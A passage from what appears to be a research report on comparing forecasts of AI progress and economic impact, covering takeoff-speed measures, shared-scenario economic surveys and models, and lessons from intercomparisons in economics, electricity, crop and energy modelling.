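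Other differences are in the equations, so they would remain even if every model used the same parameter values. Tadepalli leaves out computing for experiments. He also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than the best people as merely a more efficient one, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on such superhuman judgement. Most models hold $\lambda$ constant, so that each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible when automation multiplies the number of researchers enormously, because research can only be split into so many useful tasks at once. On that account, a technological explosion is still probable but could come later.

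The conclusions of Cunningham and colleagues may be compatible with Tadepalli's, since a loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold as AI takes on more research tasks. To find out, organisers could ask both teams to report the strength of the loop in the same years, once with fixed hardware and once with hardware growing along a shared path. Comparing the two runs would also show how much of each model's acceleration depends on new chips.

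### Which measure of takeoff speed to report

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. Christiano asks whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. The AI Futures Project measures the time from an automated coder to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

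The same trajectory can be slow on one of these measures and fast on another. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in January 2028, an automated coder arrives in January 2033, and superintelligence follows in January 2034. World output then grows by 10, 20, 25 and 30 percent in the next four years, as companies build robots and reorganise their work. The AI Futures Project's measure gives a takeoff of one year, which most people would call fast. Davidson's gives six years, somewhat longer than his best guess of five. Christiano would call the takeoff slow, because output doubles over the four years (1.10 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 1.30 is about 2.1) before it has doubled in any single year.

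None of the measures suits every model. Christiano's works only for models that include the economy, and the automated coder appears in few models besides the AI Futures Project's. Davidson's comes closest to suiting them all, but some models never reach its end point. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that AI can do approaches 100 percent without reaching it, and Kwa's S-shaped curve has the same property.

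The best headline measure for an intercomparison is therefore probably the time from 20 to 90 percent automation of AI research tasks. Teams should also report the whole path and the growth rate of software efficiency in each year, because much of the fast progress that matters for safety may come after 90 percent. Teams that model the economy should add yearly world output so that organisers can apply Christiano's test themselves. Teams whose models produce both an automated coder and superintelligence could optionally report the time between them.

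The path of automation would show differences that a single date hides. On Tadepalli's central values, going from 50 to 99 percent of research tasks takes a little over four doublings of the task horizon, or about a year and a half at the recent pace. In the middle of Kwa's range, the same step takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute, which would take about five years even if effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the rate in the 2025 update of Davidson's model. Both models rely on educated guesses about work that AI cannot do yet, and neither headline result shows how much those guesses differ.

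Comparing these models requires a common list of research tasks with common weights. Tadepalli weights tasks by the working time they take and Davidson by their economic value, so 20 percent automation means different things in their models. Anthropic has sorted its own AI research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the overall shares, so other teams cannot yet run their models on the list.

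## Economic forecasts made under shared scenarios

Forecasting growth, wages or jobs requires judging how much work AI can do, how quickly firms will use it and what displaced workers will do next. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and fourteen co-authors, gave several groups of people the same AI scenarios and compared their economic forecasts. Korinek and colleagues built their scenarios by running a single model under three sets of assumptions. Comparing the two projects shows how much two "fast AI" scenarios can differ.

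### The survey and its scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Experts earned $100 an hour, and respondents took about eight hours on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (about 3 percent) finished. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent. This changed the results little.

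Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever human drivers can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

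A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do now. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay the use of such systems, so respondents had to forecast adoption themselves.

Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast GDP growth, TFP growth, labour force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work) and the wealth share of the richest tenth of households. They also forecast eleven other measures, including unemployment and the labour share. They forecast each outcome for 2030 and 2050, once based on their own view of the future and once under each scenario. The scenarios stop in 2030, so two people who accepted the same one could still imagine very different AI in 2050.

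The researchers checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100 percent and that their scenario forecasts were consistent with their overall forecast. They invited people who failed a check to revise their answers. The economists' forecasts are also roughly consistent as a group. On average, they gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent, and their median growth forecasts to 2030 under those scenarios were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent. Weighting the forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.47 percent, compared with an overall median of 2.5 percent.

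### Results by group

The table gives median forecasts, with growth as a yearly average over the five years up to the date.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth to 2030, own view | Growth to 2030, rapid | Growth to 2050, own view | Growth to 2050, rapid | Participation in 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts (companies and policy) | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
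| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The groups' forecasts differ little up to 2030. Most respondents expected much better AI, yet no group's median growth forecast approached 10 percent, even in the rapid scenario. The economists' rapid-scenario forecast of 3.5 percent growth for 2050 is below the American average of about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973. They expected larger changes in labor force participation, which they forecast would fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050 in the rapid scenario and 59.2 percent in the slow one. The researchers attribute the difference between the two scenarios, equivalent to about 10 million workers, to AI.

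The economists gave written reasons to doubt double-digit growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Work that still needs people would limit the gains from automating the rest, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a slow start, but precedent is a weaker guide to a scenario where machines outperform people at most tasks, which is itself unprecedented.

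The survey may also have biased the forecasts towards historical trends, because its interface displayed historical data prominently. A separate expert panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts. Experts may think capabilities matter little for growth by 2030, or both groups may have started from the historical trend and adjusted too little.

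### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Cunningham had argued that economic forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger's team tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts. For an outcome $Y$ and a scenario $s$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid s]\big)$$

The first term is the variation that remains when everyone assumes the same scenario, and the second is the variation from not knowing which scenario will happen. The researchers then divided each term into individuals' own uncertainty and disagreement between individuals.

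For the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, uncertainty about the effects of a given scenario makes up 94.9 percent of the variance, with 78.7 points from individual uncertainty and 16.1 from disagreement among the economists. Uncertainty about which capability scenario will happen makes up the other 5.1 percent, of which disagreement is only 0.3 points. Disagreement about effects is therefore roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about capabilities. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7 percent of the variance, against 0.2 percent for disagreement about which scenario will happen.

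The ratio depends heavily on these economists expecting AI to have a small effect. The published shares imply that average growth in the rapid scenario is about one percentage point higher than in the other two. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Moving from the lower probability to the higher adds just 0.13 points to expected growth. Their growth forecasts within the rapid scenario vary far more, and the middle half runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. If the sample had included people who expect rapid AI to bring 30 percent growth, the same difference in probabilities would have changed expected growth by more than three points. Cunningham compared published estimates that do include such forecasts, so his conclusion and the survey's could both be right about the people they cover.

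The calculation also understates disagreement about capabilities in two ways. First, the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios because they had full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for overall views. The economists disagreed most about the probability of the slow scenario, with the middle half of their answers running from 16.8 to 60 percent, and the merger counts some of that as disagreement about effects. The slow and moderate growth forecasts differ by only 0.6 points, so the miscounted part is probably only one or two percent of the total variance, too little to overturn the result. Second, the researchers dropped the 11 to 21 percent of economists' answers, depending on the question, that implied impossible distributions. An answer is more likely to do so if it combines a high probability of rapid progress with a narrow overall range, so the exclusions may have removed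 some of the people who expected the most from AI.

Respondents may also have interpreted the rapid scenario differently, because it combines cognitive work with robotics and has no upper limit. The written explanations suggest that those who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Because most departed in the same direction, the researchers think ambiguity explains little of the disagreement.

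### From capability to GDP, wages and unemployment

Korinek and colleagues model how a scenario leads to a growth rate. The inputs behind their TFP gains imply that by 2030 AI performs 4, 12 and 30 percent of the economy's labour tasks in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios respectively. The rest of the model determines who receives the gains and what happens to the workers.

AI either helps a worker do a task or does the task alone. It does 50, 75 or 90 percent of its tasks alone, depending on the scenario. When it takes over a task completely, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of the machines, even if the cost saving is small. Workers regain some pay through new tasks in the modest scenario, which adds one for every two automated, and in the substantial scenario, which adds one for every four. The extreme scenario adds none.

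If AI automates a share $z$ of labour tasks and $n$ new tasks appear for each one automated, the change in the labour share $s_L$ is approximately

$$\Delta \ln s_L \approx -(1-n)\,z \;+\; (1-\sigma)\,z\,a \;-\; (1-\sigma)\,\frac{s_K}{s_L}\,c$$

Here $a$ is the fall in the log of a task's cost, $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (0.5 in this model), $s_K$ is capital's share of income and $c$ is the rise in the log of capital's rental cost. In the substantial scenario, $z$ is 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.09. The first term, the wages lost to machines, is −0.068. The second is +0.020, because tasks are poor substitutes and spending shifts towards the work that people still do. The third is −0.015, because capital becomes scarcer and earns more. Together they reduce the labour share from 60 percent to about 56.4 percent, and the exact solution is 56.1 percent.

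GDP rises by much more than TFP because automated tasks need more capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1 percent above its path without AI. The capital stock is 13.8 percent larger, which adds about five percentage points and brings the GDP gain to 8.3 percent.

The unemployment part of the model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (62 percent) and all others. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. Wages fall towards the level at which all of them would have jobs, but only half of the gap closes each year, and employers lay off the people they no longer want at the current wage. Laid-off workers look for jobs in other occupations, where their search is 17, 8 or 4 percent as effective as in their own.

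| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
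| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

One assumption shared by all three scenarios, how much the capital stock grows when its return rises, has a large effect on the results. Korinek and colleagues assume 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in the rental cost. If it is 1 percent instead, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher. If capital is unlimited at the current return, the GDP gain is 43 percent and the average wage is 30 percent higher. A shortage of data centres and power plants, which the surveyed economists stressed, would put the economy nearer the low end of this range.

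The other assumption is how fast wages adjust. With fully flexible wages, the extreme scenario reduces cognitive workers' pay by 42 percent and leaves their unemployment rate at 2.6 percent. With very rigid wages, their pay rises by 2.8 percent and their unemployment rate reaches 24 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that economists have no agreed value for this parameter.

The model also leaves out robotics and the fall in spending that mass layoffs could cause. It assumes that a displaced worker who finds a job in another occupation immediately earns the full wage there, which makes the transition look easier than it usually is.

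### Whether the two fastest scenarios describe the same world

The survey's rapid scenario describes more capable AI than the extreme scenario. It includes robots that can work in any factory, while the extreme scenario has no advances in robotics and assumes AI can do about 80 percent of cognitive work. But the extreme scenario also assumes that AI does 60 percent of the work it can do, whereas the survey let economists forecast adoption themselves. They expected generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours by 2030 in the rapid scenario. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of all labour tasks, nine-tenths of them without a worker.

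The published growth rates also cover different periods. The 15.4 percent figure is growth over the twelve months before 2030, and the survey's 3.3 percent is a five-year average. The model's GDP index implies five-year averages of about 2.3, 3.7 and 7.9 percent for its three scenarios. Similar conversions give the other rows below.

| Measure | Economists, rapid | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
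|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average GDP growth, 2025 to 2029 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Average TFP growth, same years | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Fall in labour share by 2030 (points) | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| Employment in 2030, relative to slow or no AI | about −5% | −0.1% | −0.8% | −8.4% |

On growth and the labour share, the survey's fastest scenario resembles the model's middle one. On employment it is closer to the model's extreme scenario, though the −5 percent is rough because it combines the economists' median forecasts of participation and unemployment. The employment results differ because the model's labour force is the same size with or without AI. Displaced workers in the model become unemployed and keep looking for work, while the economists expected many of them to stop looking. In the rapid scenario, they forecast only 6 percent unemployment but a fall in participation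 to about 59 percent by 2030. Comparing only unemployment rates would miss most of the job losses they expected.

The economists also forecast faster TFP growth but slower GDP growth than in the substantial scenario, so they must have expected less additional capital, fewer workers or both. Organisers could not see this from GDP growth forecasts alone, but they could if they also asked for TFP and employment.

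Neither project would give modelling teams a scenario they could all use as it stands. The survey describes AI capabilities with examples such as a Pulitzer-quality book, which a model can't take as an input. Korinek and colleagues use numerical inputs, but these combine what AI can do with how much firms use it, and many teams would want to forecast adoption themselves. A shared scenario should give the share of cognitive tasks AI can do in each year, a separate share for physical tasks, and the cost relative to human labour. Teams could then run it once with their own adoption forecast and once with a prescribed adoption path. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much of the teams' disagreement comes from their adoption forecasts.

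### The public's assumptions run through a model

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, asking for assumptions instead of economic forecasts. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The researchers ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who completed every question. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent above its path without AI, which implies average growth of about 3.7 percent a year.

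The public in Karger's survey forecast 2.4 percent when asked directly. The comparison is rough because the two surveys reached different people at different times, but Hadshar's tournament forecasters showed a similar gap on timelines. People's assumptions seem to imply faster change than they expect when asked for the outcome itself. To translate the eight tasks into economic effects, Korinek and colleagues assumed that an AI able to do all eight could do 95 percent of knowledge work.

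### Economic outputs that every model could report

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher. Income from capital is 81 percent higher, and total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent lower. GDP alone is therefore not enough to judge the effect on workers, since a reader who saw only the growth rate would probably conclude that they were much better off.

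GDP also leaves out most of the value people get from using AI at home. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some respondents who forecast high growth doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure after very rapid progress, partly because it is unclear whether GDP would include economic activity in space.

Five outputs would cover most of what current economic models can say about production, work and investment.

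| Output | Definition |
|---|---|
| GDP growth | Real growth in each calendar year, plus the level relative to the team's own path without AI |
| TFP growth | Growth in total factor productivity in each calendar year |
| Labour share | Wages and benefits as a percentage of GDP, plus the change since a common base year |
| Employment | People in work as a percentage of the adult population |
| Compute investment | Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres as a percentage of GDP |

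Reporting annual values would prevent another comparison between a final-year rate and a five-year average. The change in the labour share matters because the starting levels differ. The survey used 55.5 percent for 2025, and Korinek and colleagues use 60 percent for 2024. A reader who compared only the 2030 levels would mistake part of that difference for an effect of AI.

Organisers can also use this list to estimate the average wage, which changes in proportion to GDP times the labour share, divided by employment. For the extreme scenario, this gives a wage about 9 percent above the path without AI, close to the published 9.7 percent. The average doesn't show how wages differ between cognitive and other workers, so teams that model these groups separately should also report a wage for each.

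Compute investment is the hardest output to collect. Compute-based models could report it, but Korinek and colleagues' model combines chips with all other machines and buildings in a single kind of capital. The survey's closest measure is AI's share of US electricity use, which the economists expected to rise from about 1 percent in 2024 to 7.4 percent by 2030 in the rapid scenario. Teams that can't separate compute should report total investment and leave the compute entry blank, because an invented figure would look like a forecast.

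## How much to standardize: evidence from repeated analyses and electricity models

Most economic teams could report GDP growth or the labour share without changing their models. Using shared inputs is more demanding, because a team that replaces its own numbers with the organisers' may not believe the resulting forecast. But shared inputs let readers see how much of a disagreement comes from the models' equations.

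Sharing an input also hides uncertainty about it. For growth in spending on the largest training run, for example, the superforecasters' range in Hadshar's study did not overlap with Epoch AI's. An exercise that fixed one growth rate would report a narrower range of dates, although nobody would know any more about spending.

An error in a shared number is also hard to notice, because it moves all the forecasts together. If organisers had adopted Epoch's range in the summer of 2023, every model would have used a growth rate that Epoch more than doubled that October.

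Two projects outside AI forecasting give some idea of what standardizing achieves. One had economists answer the same question three times under increasingly strict rules, and the other ran four models of the US electricity system on the same inputs.

### One question, three rounds

For *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) asked 146 research teams how much a US immigration programme had raised the chance that eligible people worked full-time. The programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, began in 2012 and gave temporary work permits to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children. All the teams used 2006 to 2016 data from the same government survey.

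In the first round, teams received the programme's eligibility rules and chose almost everything else themselves, including whom to compare with the eligible group. In the second, the organisers defined both groups exactly and told teams to compare how employment changed in each after 2012. In the third, the organisers kept this design and gave teams a cleaned data set with both groups marked. Teams could not clean it further or drop anyone.

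The table covers 145 teams, excluding one that misunderstood the task. Estimates are in percentage points, and the "middle half" runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Result | Round 1: free choice | Round 2: shared design | Round 3: shared design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Width of the middle half of estimates | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| The same, giving precise estimates more weight | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
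| Standard deviation of estimates | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Width of the middle half of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |

By the third round, nearly every team was analysing the same 17,382 observations, but the standard deviation of the estimates was no lower than at the start. A few extreme answers kept it high, including one of −81 points and one of +65. None of the organisers' pre-planned tests showed a significant fall in the variance of the estimates. Since extreme answers dominate the variance, those tests could easily have missed a narrowing among the middle estimates.

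The spread grew in the second round largely because most teams didn't follow the new definition exactly. One table in the paper implies that 47 of the 145 did, but the share is 20 to 25 percent in the text. Some teams included people who had arrived at age 16, although the definition required arrival before their 16th birthday. A few selected non-veterans instead of veterans, probably because they misread a survey code. Teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get estimates close to those of the third round, while the other teams' estimates stayed close to those of the first.

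Standardizing also raised the median estimate. The third-round median of 5.0 points is almost at the 75th percentile of the first round, so someone who saw only the last round would have thought the programme's effect was much larger than the first round suggested. The organisers' design isn't necessarily the right one. Their first-round instructions mistakenly left out the rule that eligible people must have finished high school or served in the military, and correcting this may account for some of the change between the first two rounds.

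AI forecasters do not analyse one common data set, so the size of these changes is weak evidence of how far their results would converge. The closest equivalent is METR's series of task horizons, which only some of the models use. The economists also seem to have been less attached to their choices than AI modellers are. A team's estimate in one round barely predicted its estimate in the next (correlations below 0.2), which suggests that much of the original spread came from choices the teams would readily make differently. *GATE* and Acemoglu's formula differ by design, and a common file of inputs would not remove those differences.

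Written instructions would probably cause the same trouble in an AI exercise, because trained researchers had this trouble even with a precise definition in front of them. Organisers should therefore supply the inputs as numbers in a file and check which values each team's code used. Teams that used the same inputs could still get different results.

### Four electricity models on the same inputs

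Electricity planners use models that find the cheapest combination of power plants, batteries and transmission lines to meet demand in every hour. Henry, Eshraghi and colleagues (2021) noted in *Promoting reproducibility and increased collaboration in electric sector capacity expansion models* that earlier comparisons of these models could not separate the effect of inputs from that of equations. Their benchmark covered a single period and five kinds of new power plant. In *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison*, Schivley, Barone and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison of four open-source models (GenX, Switch, Temoa and USENSYS).

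One data tool supplied all four models with fuel prices, existing power plants, hourly wind and sunshine, demand, construction costs and subsidies for 26 zones of the continental United States up to 2050. The teams aligned their assumptions before running the models. They then compared results for one base case, fixed what differed, and repeated the process for a wider set of cases.

Schivley and colleagues separated scenarios from configurations. A scenario describes the world, such as a national cap on carbon emissions. A configuration is a choice about how to set up the model, such as how many weeks of weather it simulates. They believe that much of what other comparisons attribute to differences between models comes from teams choosing different configurations.

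In the base configuration, total system costs differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent across the four models, both under current policies and on a path to net-zero emissions. The way the teams worked makes this agreement less surprising. The models calculate costs differently, so the teams ran every model's plan through GenX to get comparable figures. During the project, they also added features to their models, including some they had originally expected certain models to lack. Most of the gaps they investigated came from errors in input data, accidental differences in configuration, or small differences in how the models timed investments and plant closures.

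Changing the configuration had larger effects, especially on emissions and the mix of technologies. The most important choice was whether power plants close at a fixed age or when they become uneconomic. If they close when uneconomic, about half of US coal capacity disappears immediately under current policies, and about 85 percent in the net-zero scenario. Adding realistic limits on how quickly plants can start up and change output lowered emissions by 8 to 12 percent from 2040 onward in the net-zero scenario, but raised them by 4 percent in 2030 and 10 percent in 2050 under current policies. Simulating 20 weeks of weather instead of 52 raised costs by about 3 percent.

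Costs were generally within about 10 percent of one another across all models and configurations, even where the plans differed greatly, because many different power systems cost about the same. Models of AI's economic impact could likewise project similar GDP growth but different effects on jobs, as the surveyed economists and Korinek's substantial scenario nearly do. An exercise that reported only one number would miss such differences.

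The project's four models also shared an error. All of them set the 2027 emissions cap at 847 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which was the 2025 figure in the study the teams had used. The 2027 figure was 494 million. Comparing the models with one another could not have exposed the mistake, because all four had the same wrong number.

In a blog post about the project, *Harmonizing energy models for better climate policy*, Blackhurst, Wade and colleagues (2025) argue that similar results from four models make the policy findings more robust. This agreement does reduce the chance that a finding comes from a quirk in one team's code. But every model assumed that electricity demand would grow by 72 percent between 2027 and 2050, so their agreement doesn't show what would happen if data centres pushed demand higher.

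The 0.2 percent figure is a poor guide to what AI modellers could expect. Once the inputs are set, an electricity planner has a well-defined problem with a lowest possible cost, and a model that misses it by a wide margin is wrong somewhere. AI forecasters have no agreed problem to solve, and much of their disagreement is about the equations. If Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model were revised until their dates matched, one would probably have to adopt the other's assumptions about the task horizon, which would hide their most informative disagreement from readers.

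Organisers of an AI exercise should therefore let teams correct errors after seeing each other's results, but ask them to keep the original run if they change an equation. The search for errors is also worth copying, because the bug in *AI 2027*'s model was found only after publication, and a side-by-side comparison on common inputs might have exposed it earlier.

The instructions should also cover how models are configured. Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising for the long game*, found that energy modellers rarely discuss how far ahead their models plan, although studies that test this choice regularly find that it strongly affects results. A model that plans towards a fixed final year also looks less far ahead as that year approaches, so it undervalues investments that take long to pay off. *GATE*'s planner could have the same problem if organisers told every team to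 stop in 2040. Teams with a planning model should run it well past the last year they report.

### Three runs for each team

Crop scientists have already used both team-chosen and shared inputs in one exercise. In the protocol *The Global Gridded Crop Model Intercomparison* (Elliott, Müller and colleagues, 2015), each team first ran its model with its own best guesses for every input, and then with planting dates, growing seasons and fertilizer use supplied by the organisers. A third run removed any nitrogen shortage, so that models without a nitrogen cycle could be compared fairly with models that have one.

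Even the "fully harmonized" run left a lot unstandardized. *The Global Gridded Crop Model Intercomparison phase 1 simulation dataset* (Müller, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 14 teams could not align their soil settings, for example. Müller and colleagues consider the remaining differences partly an asset, because farming practices vary and are undocumented in most of the world, so a range of assumptions may represent them better than one official value. A range may also be better for the training requirement $T$ and the returns to research, for which nobody has a reliable value either.

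An AI exercise would work best with three runs per team.

| Run | What teams share | What it adds | Cost to a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own best forecast | Output definitions and a cutoff date for data | The real range of beliefs | Low: mostly converting existing results |
| A few shared inputs | Measurable quantities, such as growth in computing power | How much each forecast depends on those quantities | Moderate: one rerun and some unit conversion |
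| As many shared inputs as the model accepts | Judgements too, such as $T$ or the returns to research | How much depends on judgements, and how much on equations | High: possibly new code, and overriding parts of the model |

If $s$ stands for the shared inputs, the gap between two teams' own forecasts splits into three parts:

$$f_A(x_A) - f_B(x_B) = [f_A(x_A) - f_A(s)] + [f_A(s) - f_B(s)] + [f_B(s) - f_B(x_B)]$$

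The outer terms are the changes that each team's own inputs make to its forecast, and the middle term is the gap between the models on shared inputs. Hadshar's results allow this calculation. With Cotra's model as A, the Direct Approach as B, and the superforecasters' predictions as $s$, the median years were 2050 and 2036 on the modellers' inputs, and about 2090 and 2065 on the superforecasters'. The 14-year gap is therefore −40 + 25 + 29. The published dates looked fairly close only because Cotra's inputs moved her model's date about 40 years earlier, while Epoch's moved its model's date about 29 years earlier.

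The 25 years do not come only from differences in model structure, because each model kept its own distribution for $T$. A third run could impose the same $T$ on both models. But the Direct Approach exists mainly to calculate $T$, and without that step the two models do almost the same arithmetic, so their results would be close. That would show that their disagreement comes from $T$, but not which distribution for $T$ is right. The third run's results are therefore useful for diagnosis but should not appear in a summary as forecasts.

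The middle run separates disagreements that new data could settle from those it can't settle yet. In a few years, analysts will know how fast computing power grew, but the returns to research may stay uncertain until AI does much more of the research. If teams went straight from their own forecasts to the most standardized run, they couldn't tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

Keeping each team's own forecast also provides a check on the shared numbers. If adopting the shared numbers moves nearly every date several years in the same direction, organisers should recheck those numbers. The electricity project reported no runs on the teams' own inputs, so it had no such check on the emissions cap.

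Teams have to submit these forecasts before they receive the shared inputs. In the crop project, some teams had the same settings in both runs, including one that set up its model during the project. Folberth, Elliott and colleagues (2019) explain in *Parameterization-induced uncertainties and impacts of crop management harmonization* that the effect of harmonizing could not be measured for those teams.

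Folberth and colleagues also examined five global crop models built on the same core program, EPIC, and found that their yields still varied a lot with the settings each team had chosen, though differences between core programs were generally larger. An AI exercise could test this by asking two teams to run Davidson's model independently. The researcher who updated that model in 2025 moved its predicted date by about eleven years by changing two inputs, so the person running it may matter about as much as the model.

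As with the nitrogen-free run, teams whose models let AI speed up research could also do an extra run with that feedback switched off, which would allow a fair comparison with compute-based models that lack it. Davidson has already run his own model this way.

The third run takes the most work. The electricity comparison took four teams two years, with money from the Sloan Foundation. Schivley and colleagues found it especially hard to tell whether a gap came from a misread parameter or from a real difference between models. The amount of work would vary widely among AI teams. Kwa could probably do all three runs of his small model in a few days, but *GATE*'s developers would have to override its investment planner.

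The first two runs should therefore be compulsory and the third optional. The crop protocol limited the burden in a similar way, requiring at least four crops and two outputs and leaving the rest to what each team could manage. Getting teams to the first submission may be the hardest part. In the economists' experiment, 141 of 295 eligible participants never finished the first round, despite an offer of $2,000 and co-authorship for completing all three. Only eight more dropped out after that.

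### When one name covers two quantities

A modeller could object that the most standardized run would not be a meaningful comparison, because a parameter with the same name can mean different things in two models. This happens with the elasticity $\sigma$ in the papers on research feedback, and with exposure and adoption in the three productivity estimates built on one formula.

The electricity teams had this problem with the cost of building a power plant. Some models take the whole construction cost as input, and others take a yearly payment that includes interest. At 5 percent interest over 30 years, a plant that costs $1,000 per kilowatt has a yearly payment of about $65 per kilowatt. A team that entered 65 where its model needed 1,000 would understate the construction cost by a factor of about 15.

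Such mix-ups happen even when teams share a data set. In the third round of the economists' experiment, every team had the same file with the same people marked as eligible. The organisers asked each team how many eligible people it had analysed and told teams to leave out the years before the programme began, but many counted those years anyway. The 25th percentile of the answers was about 5,100 and the median was about 11,400.

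Modellers can often avoid the problem by sharing an outcome that both models calculate, rather than a parameter. For example, organisers could specify that ten times as many researchers, with computing power held fixed, would speed up software progress 1.8 times. In the formula that combines labour and experimental computing with equal weights, this corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.5 if researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Kwa's model has no such $\sigma$, but setting its exponent on labour, $\alpha$, to 0.26 gives the same speedup, because $10^{0.26}$ is about 1.8. Each team would find its own parameter value and publish the conversion.

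The two models match only at the point where the teams calibrated them. With a thousand times as many researchers, the first formula gives a speedup of 2 and Kwa's gives 6. That threefold difference comes from the equations. Forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on this range, where AI multiplies research labour far beyond anything companies have tried. The test can't be run on some models. Biological Anchors, for example, does not model researchers, so its entry for this input should stay blank.

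## Who convenes and why teams take part: energy and epidemic modelling

Converting parameters and rerunning a model can take a team from days to months, and no AI forecaster is obliged to do it for someone else's exercise. Energy modellers have joined comparisons run from Stanford University since 1976, and epidemic modellers completed a new comparison every two or three months during the COVID-19 pandemic. Organisers in both fields needed a host that the teams trusted and some reason for them to come back.

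### Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum

Governments began to rely on energy models in the 1970s, after the first oil embargo. US officials built a large one to plan for independence from foreign oil, and the staff working on it soon learned that the goal was unrealistic. The Energy Modeling Forum (EMF) started in 1976 to make such models more useful to the people who act on their results. Huntington (2021), a member of the forum, looks back on its studies in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*.

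Each study has a temporary working group of modelling teams and of people who use models, such as government analysts. The group picks a policy question and agrees on scenarios. Each team then runs its own model, and the group works out why the results differ. In 1979 the organisers wrote down five principles for this work:

- keep users involved throughout
- compare models without ranking them
- tie every comparison to a real energy issue
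- let many people take part in choosing topics, forming groups and spreading the results
- leave each model in the hands of its developers

The organisers acknowledged a drawback to the last principle. Outsiders who run a model are a better check on it, but complex models need the skill of the people who built them. The rule against ranking let the forum avoid the hard problem of deciding which model is right, and it presumably made joining less risky.

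The first study, published in 1977, asked how much long-run economic output would fall if energy became scarce. The group explained the range of answers with a simple model, in which the result depended mostly on how easily the economy could replace energy with other inputs (the elasticity of substitution). Models of AI research differ in a similar elasticity, between labour and computing. Organisers can draw the simple model's results as a curve and plot each team's answer against it, so that readers can see why a team's answer is high or low. Huntington finds this very effective but underused. It requires someone to understand all the models before writing the scenarios, and participants object when the simple model omits a factor they consider critical.

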